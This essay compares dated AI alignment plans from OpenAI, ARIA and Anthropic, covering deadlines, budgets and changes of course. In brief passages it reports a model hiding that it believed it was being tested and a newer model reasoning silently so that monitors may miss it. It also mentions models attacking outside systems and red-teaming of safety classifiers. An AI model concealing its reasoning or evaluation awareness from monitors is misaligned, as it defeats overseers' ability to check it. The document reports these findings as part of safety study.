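| The next test that would be safe to run | A somewhat stronger model, in containment, on questions whose answers researchers will learn later |
| When the record expires | The arrival of a new model generation, or the failure of an assumption |

At a gate, "not yet testable" would have to count as a fail. A manager who treated it as a missing score would give untested methods an advantage over methods that had been tested and scored badly. The company could still use an untested method as a backup.

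How long the label lasts depends on how quickly AI improves. If each generation is only slightly more capable than the last, developers can test a method on the next one while they can still recover from a failure, and gradually extend the range in which the method is rated. But Anthropic's *Risk Report* lists as a limitation that relevant capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale. The relevant environment would then exist, but the developer might already be relying on the method in it.

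## What became of alignment plans with goals and dates

OpenAI, the British research funder ARIA and Anthropic have each published plans that attach dates or budgets to work on making AI systems safe. It is too early to know whether any of these plans would work for systems far more capable than people. But anyone can compare what each organisation promised with what it delivered, and look at its reasons for changing its plan.

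### OpenAI's four-year goal

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) set the goal of solving the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years, which means by July 2027. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, and Jan Leike would lead a new team. It would build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability, then use large amounts of computing power to scale up that researcher's work. Building the first one had three parts:

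- A training method for tasks that people find hard to judge. This covered scalable oversight, and research on how a model extends what it learns on supervised tasks to unsupervised ones.
- Validation of the trained model, through automated searches for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble inside the network.
- A stress test of the whole pipeline. The team would deliberately train misaligned models and check that its methods caught the worst kinds of misalignment.

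The list looks like the upper levels of a WBS, and the stress test depends on the other two parts because it tests them. But the announcement gave no date for any of the parts, and OpenAI expected to add new research areas as it learned more. To count as a solution, the work would have to include evidence and arguments that convinced the machine learning and safety community. That standard is sensible for a research result, but managers could not use it to measure progress in the first year.

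The team lasted about ten months, a little over a fifth of the planned time. In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike resigned, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its work into other research groups. Leike wrote publicly that OpenAI had put products ahead of safety and that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Sutskever had voted in November 2023 to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days.

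OpenAI had promised the work 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, spread over four years. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing unnamed sources, that the team never received this share. Outsiders could not easily check whether OpenAI was keeping the pledge, partly because it set no yearly amounts. If the pledge came to 100 units, the company could have kept it by supplying 5 in each of the first three years and 85 in the last, which would have left the researchers unable to run most of their experiments for three years.

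These causes are all organisational. Neither leader said publicly that the research had reached a dead end, and Leike joined Anthropic within weeks to continue the same kind of work. Some of the team's results also remained in use after the team ended. In December 2023 it had published experiments on training a strong model with a weaker model's labels. These introduced the "performance gap recovered" score, which Wen and colleagues later gave to their automated researchers.

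So the team's end is weak evidence about whether four years would have been enough. It doesn't make the date look realistic either, since the announcement never explained why the work should take four years and not ten. What it does illustrate is a risk that technical schedules usually leave out. Suppose there is a 25 percent chance each year that a company disbands a research team or starves it of resources. The chance that a four-year project keeps its team to the end is then

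0.75⁴ = 32 percent,

even if the science goes perfectly. A team that splits the work into one-year pieces, each useful by itself, has less to lose.

### What ARIA's technical areas needed from each other

ARIA, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, started its Safeguarded AI programme in 2024 to show that AI could run critical systems, such as power grids, under mathematical guarantees of safety. A "gatekeeper" would let an AI system act only if its output came with a guarantee that software could check.

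For a power grid, someone must first write a mathematical model of how the grid behaves and a specification, such as an upper limit on the chance of a blackout. An AI system then designs a controller and produces a certificate showing that the controller meets the specification. A small, trusted program checks the certificate.

This arrangement works because checking a certificate can be much easier than finding one. Suppose a controller halves the grid's deviation from its target, x, every minute. A suitable certificate is the function V = x², because after one minute its value is

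(x / 2)² = V / 4.

The function V falls to a quarter of its value each minute, so the deviation must shrink towards zero. Nobody could write such a function by hand for most real grids, but an AI system might find one, and the checker would not have to trust that system.

ARIA divided the programme into three technical areas. The last column spells out the dependencies that this workflow implies.

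| Original technical area | What it would produce | What it needed from the other areas |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scaffolding | Languages for models and specifications, and software to check proofs | Real cases from area 3, to know what kinds of system the languages had to describe |
| 2. Machine learning | AI systems specialised in using those tools | The tools from area 1 and realistic problems from area 3 |
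| 3. Applications | Demonstrations on systems that combine software and physical equipment | The tools from area 1 and the AI systems from area 2 |

On paper, area 2 was on the critical path, because the demonstrations needed AI systems that could use the tools.

### Why ARIA stopped the machine learning phase

In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the second phase of area 2, for which it had set aside £18 million. The programme's director, David Dalrymple, explained the decision in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Every leading AI model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than Dalrymple expected, and METR's measurements were consistent with this. Dalrymple now expected ordinary models to gain many of the necessary abilities soon, and therefore expected a dedicated team to add much less.

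Whether the original plan was reasonable or wasteful depended on the forecast of AI progress. Suppose the team needed two years to build its specialised systems. If general-purpose models took three years to reach the same level, the £18 million would buy a year's head start. If they took one year, it would buy no head start, however well the team did its work.

The decision was quick and somewhat accidental. Applications for the second phase were about to close when Dalrymple told two colleagues that ARIA would probably choose none of the applicants. ARIA's chief technology officer asked why they didn't just stop, and the chief executive agreed. Dalrymple says that until then it had not seemed possible to depart from the selection process so late.

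Dividing the area into phases saved the money, because ARIA had not yet committed it when the forecast changed. But the selection was set up to find the best team, and whether a team was still needed came up only in conversation. That question should come first at a gate, and the applicants would also have preferred to know the answer before writing their proposals.

The forecast looks accurate so far, at least for programming. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, cites a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 rewrote a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit without help. The test's designers estimated that a human engineer would have needed 2 to 17 weeks.

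Of the three areas, general AI progress overtook only area 2, which AI companies had commercial reasons to work on anyway. They had much less reason to build a shared language for models of power grids and hospitals. Dalrymple now hopes the companies will use the toolkit as training material, since a proof checker gives an AI model feedback that is hard to cheat. Better AI models could then help extend the toolkit. ARIA would get the benefit of area 2 without paying for it, but would lose control over when that benefit arrived.

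### The revised thesis

Nora Ammann, who had been the programme's technical specialist, was its director by the time the revised thesis appeared. ARIA moved the £18 million into the tools and reduced the three areas to two, tooling and applications. Tooling has four parts:

- Theory: mathematical languages that can describe many kinds of system, including ones that mix software, physical processes and neural networks.
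- Infrastructure: databases and proof checkers fast enough for many AI agents to use at once.
- Interaction: ways for people to steer and check what the agents produce.
- Social integration: ways to decide whose preferences a specification should reflect, and to let a regulator rely on a proof that someone else produced.

Ammann also gives a political reason for the change. The original programme hoped to build international agreement that powerful AI should run only behind gatekeepers. Such agreement now looks less likely to come in time, so the programme aims to make society more resilient, beginning with cybersecurity. One precedent is DARPA's HACMS programme, which protected real systems, including a helicopter, with software that engineers had mathematically proved correct. That software held up against sustained attack. Proofs of this kind have needed far more work as systems grew,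 but AI could reduce that work.

As AI does more of the proving, people have to concentrate on the specifications and assumptions, because a valid proof gives no protection against a danger the specification leaves out. A planner applying the 100 percent rule to alignment faces the same difficulty. ARIA's interaction work is partly an attempt to address it, for instance by pointing out hidden assumptions to reviewers.

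The programme is still due to end at the close of 2027, but its targets can now change. Ammann thinks AI progress is too uncertain to say how far the methods will reach, and plans to keep revising what counts as ambitious. That avoids a repeat of area 2, where events overtook the plan. It also makes failure harder to spot, because the programme is unlikely to miss targets that change with its results. One fixed commitment is to produce credible demonstrations on important systems before the programme ends.

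The thesis also depends on alignment research. The checkers are there so that nobody has to trust the AI agents blindly, but Ammann says the agents' usefulness still depends on how aligned and reliable they are. One of the programme's open questions is whether to assume that leading models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030.

### Anthropic's dated goals

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap comes closest to ordinary project management, because the company sets many smaller goals and reports on each. Anthropic introduced these roadmaps in February 2026, when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing severe risks (Anthropic, 2026). It hopes that public goals will push its departments to coordinate, and that other AI developers will publish their own.

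The two easiest goals were to launch "moonshot" security projects and to write an internal report on data retention. Anthropic had finished both by 2 April. The table lists the other main goals and their status in the October update from Anthropic (2026).

| Goal | Target date | Status on 19 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype of an extremely secure research environment | 15 May 2026, later 30 September | "Broadly achieved" |
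| Way to verify that outputs come from a particular model | September 2026 | Achieved, with a working prototype |
| Policy proposals for governments | 1 July 2026 | Achieved, as announced on 8 July |
| Training and testing Claude in line with its Constitution | 1 October 2026 | Retired |
| Automated red-teaming better than outside testers | 1 January 2027 | Achieved on 6 October |
| Automated investigation of attacks | 1 January 2027 | In progress |
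| Central records of AI development, checked by AI | 1 January 2027 | In progress |
| Wide-ranging security improvements | 1 July 2027 | In progress, with two areas added |

The red-teaming goal is the best example of a research problem that a company managed to schedule. Anthropic uses classifiers, which are models that block dangerous requests, and pays outsiders who find ways around them. The goal was to build an internal method that found these weaknesses at least as well as all the outsiders combined. In the original wording, preserved in *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), Anthropic expressed "moderate confidence" and warned that progress on a research problem can be hard to predict. The company had a technical approach in mind when it set the date, and it finished in about seven and a half months instead of the planned ten and a half.

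Anthropic compared the automated system with the best human submissions on eight questions, using three generations of classifiers. The system won 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied the other. It needed 24 to 48 hours, while the outside participants had weeks or months.

If the two sides had been evenly matched and the comparisons independent, the chance of at least 23 wins would be about 1.5 in a million. But the same eight questions appear three times, and an attack that works on one classifier may well work on the next. Counting each question only once, an evenly matched system would have a 1 in 256 chance of coming out ahead on all eight. That is still a convincing result, but the reported comparison used only classifiers for biological weapons, and the goal also covered chemical weapons.

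In May, Anthropic moved the date for its secure research environment back by four and a half months so that staff could work on wider security improvements. Early discussions had also made the company doubt that isolated networks were feasible within the next year or two. By October it had built prototype environments to measure how much such security would slow researchers down, and had listed the controls it would need. It had not put comparable effort into physical security. Calling the goal "broadly achieved" is generous unless the purpose was to learn what a secure environment would require and how much it would slow research, rather than to build one.

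### Why the alignment goal was different

Anthropic retired its only dated goal under the heading of alignment. The goal concerned Claude's Constitution, a public document that describes how the company wants its models to behave. In the May version of the roadmap, Anthropic (2026) promised to keep the constitution up to date and to check its training data against it. It also promised to assess whether models followed the constitution's spirit, include interpretability findings in those assessments, and validate its methods on deliberately misaligned models.

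Anthropic says it did most of this. It kept the Constitution current, made agreement with it a core measure in automated assessments, and used interpretability evidence in all its recent system cards, the reports it publishes on new models. It also tested its alignment arguments on deliberately misaligned models, though less extensively than it intended. The check on training data found nothing that existing reviews had missed, so the company stopped running it routinely. Anthropic retired the goal 18 days after the target date, while it considered which goals are most effective for alignment.

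Deliverables may be hard to define for alignment. The red-teaming team had opponents to beat, whereas nearly every item in the alignment goal was an activity, such as running a process or performing an assessment. A company can complete all of those activities without learning whether its models are aligned. If nobody can observe alignment directly, Anthropic may have listed activities because it had no outcome to set as a target.

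The other reading is that Anthropic could have chosen a better goal. If the check on training data found nothing, that could mean that the data was clean, or that the new process and the existing reviews missed the same problems. Suppose Anthropic had first planted 50 examples that broke the Constitution, and the existing reviews caught 30. The new process would be worth keeping if it caught 45, but the company could reasonably drop it if it caught 28, all of them among those 30. A goal such as "catch at least 40 of 50 planted examples by October" would have included a date and a target that the process could miss.

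The second reading explains more of what happened, because tests like this were available and the goal already called for work with deliberately misaligned models. But better wording would not have removed the whole difficulty, because a high score, as with model organisms, would cover only the kinds of misalignment that somebody had thought to plant. Anthropic could have scheduled such a test, but it could not have scheduled a demonstration that its models have no other kinds of misalignment.

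### A company that grades itself

By 19 October Anthropic had closed seven goals, counting its two moonshot projects separately. It judged six to be at least broadly achieved and retired the seventh. Those are good results, but Anthropic wrote the goals, chose the tests and decided whether it had passed. It also removes some details from the public version to protect its security and intellectual property. All full-time employees, the board and the trust that helps oversee the company can read the full text.

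Some features make the grades more credible. Anthropic archives the old wording of its goals, so readers can see that the red-teaming test was on record in February. It has also disclosed small failures, reporting in 2024 that it had completed a round of evaluations three days late and that some evaluations had lacked basic techniques for bringing out a model's abilities. In the same document, it lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six to avoid rushed work. An independent examiner might not have let it relax a deadline while admitting that it had missed it.

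Rewording a commitment can matter as much as changing its date. In July Anthropic altered its promise to update the public Constitution within 90 days. The 90 days used to run from an internal update of the document, and now run from the deployment of a model trained on that update. Anthropic called this a clarification, and the change is easy to defend, but the 90 days may now start later.

Anthropic says it will try not to make goals less ambitious only because it cannot carry them out. The update does not give the reason the tests on misaligned models fell short, so it is unclear whether retiring the goal went against this aim. An outside grader with access to staff could ask them for the reason. Anthropic has promised a policy proposal on such embedded evaluators by 15 December 2026, but it concerns access to models and internal information in general, not the grading of Anthropic's roadmap.

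In its annual Public Benefit Report, Anthropic (2026) lists "The technical problems of AI safety are solved" as one of five measures of its success. In a work breakdown structure, this would be the top item, but the roadmap currently has no dated alignment goal beneath it.

### The interpretability team's change of priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team made a larger change without missing any published deadline. For years it had worked towards a full account of how neural networks function, by splitting them into understandable components and describing how the components interact. Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* on 3 December that the team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

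Part of the reason is that a complete account has proved difficult, while tools that translate a model's internal activity into text have made good progress. The need has also become more urgent. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so monitors that read written reasoning may miss more. Anthropic also has to investigate real incidents, including attacks by its models on outside systems, and investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

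One of the new tools the team gained is the natural language autoencoder, which Fraser-Taliente's group built from two copies of a language model. One copy turns a pattern of internal activity into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the pattern from the description alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt pattern is close to the original. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that this does not directly reward faithful descriptions, so they checked the findings by other methods.

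During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the tool exposed cases in which the model believed it was being tested and didn't say so. It also helped AI agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model, even without access to the model's training data. Anthropic now bases some of its working monitors on such tools, but the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a main line of defence.

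The new priorities may suit an older goal better. In a 2025 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, hoped that people would understand AI systems before those systems became overwhelmingly powerful, and set the company a goal of reliably detecting most problems in models through interpretability by 2027. A team can work towards detection without explaining the whole network. The 2027 goal still stands, although Lindsey's team has given up one approach for now.

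Google DeepMind's team made a similar move a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith, 2025) describes the team's turn from ambitious reverse-engineering towards problems that bear directly on whether advanced AI goes well, with experiments to measure progress. Because two competing companies made the same decision, an internal quarrel or a budget cut is a less likely explanation than it was for Superalignment. Their agreement is weaker evidence that full explanation is infeasible, since the two teams read each other's work and face similar pressure to help with current models.

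They may also have moved too soon. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argues that researchers misread the main evidence that networks pack unrelated ideas together. Almost no neurons in the last layer of an early image model were easy to interpret, but ordinary improvements to the design made 99 to 100 percent of them easy to interpret, with the same size and training data. The paper presents this as a working hypothesis, and understanding each neuron is a long way from understanding what billions of them do together. But DARPA dropped speech recognition in 1976 for being too slow, and it later became one of Strategic Computing's successes. A company that moves most of its researchers to urgent work would be wise to keep a few on the old question.

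### Whether written plans made the changes easier to see

Most of what the three organisations delivered had a test that could be stated in advance, such as beating human testers or running a prototype. General AI progress overtook ARIA's work on specialised AI systems. The broadest aims were to solve superintelligence alignment and to explain a network completely. Work on the first ended in a reorganisation and work on the second in a change of priorities, without establishing whether either aim was achievable.

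The plans differed more in how much an outsider could learn when they changed.

| Plan | What the organisation had written down | What outsiders could see when it changed |
|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | A final date and a total amount of computing power | That the team had ended early, but not whether its research was on course |
| Safeguarded AI | Technical areas, phases and budgets | Which phase stopped, how much money moved, and why |
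| Anthropic's roadmap | Dated goals, some with tests, and an archive of old versions | Each change of date, wording or status |
| Anthropic's interpretability research | A long-term agenda | A shift that had been under way for about a year |

A final date alone was of little use. Outsiders could not have checked OpenAI's plan against its final date until July 2027, and they learned of the team's troubles from resignations and leaks. Smaller parts of a plan with their own budgets or tests were much more informative, even when the organisation cancelled them. Public goals also have a drawback, since a company that expects criticism for every missed date may set only goals it knows it can reach. One of Anthropic's new policy goals comes close to this, because the company can meet it by publishing, by 15 January 2027, either a proposal on controlling the pace of AI development or an explanation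 of why it decided against one.

Writing goals down also lets readers notice when a plan is no longer consistent. Anthropic thinks its systems could plausibly automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027. In its October roadmap, it still lists measures for upholding Claude's Constitution among the things it expects to have in place by then, but on the same page it retires the goal that was meant to deliver them.
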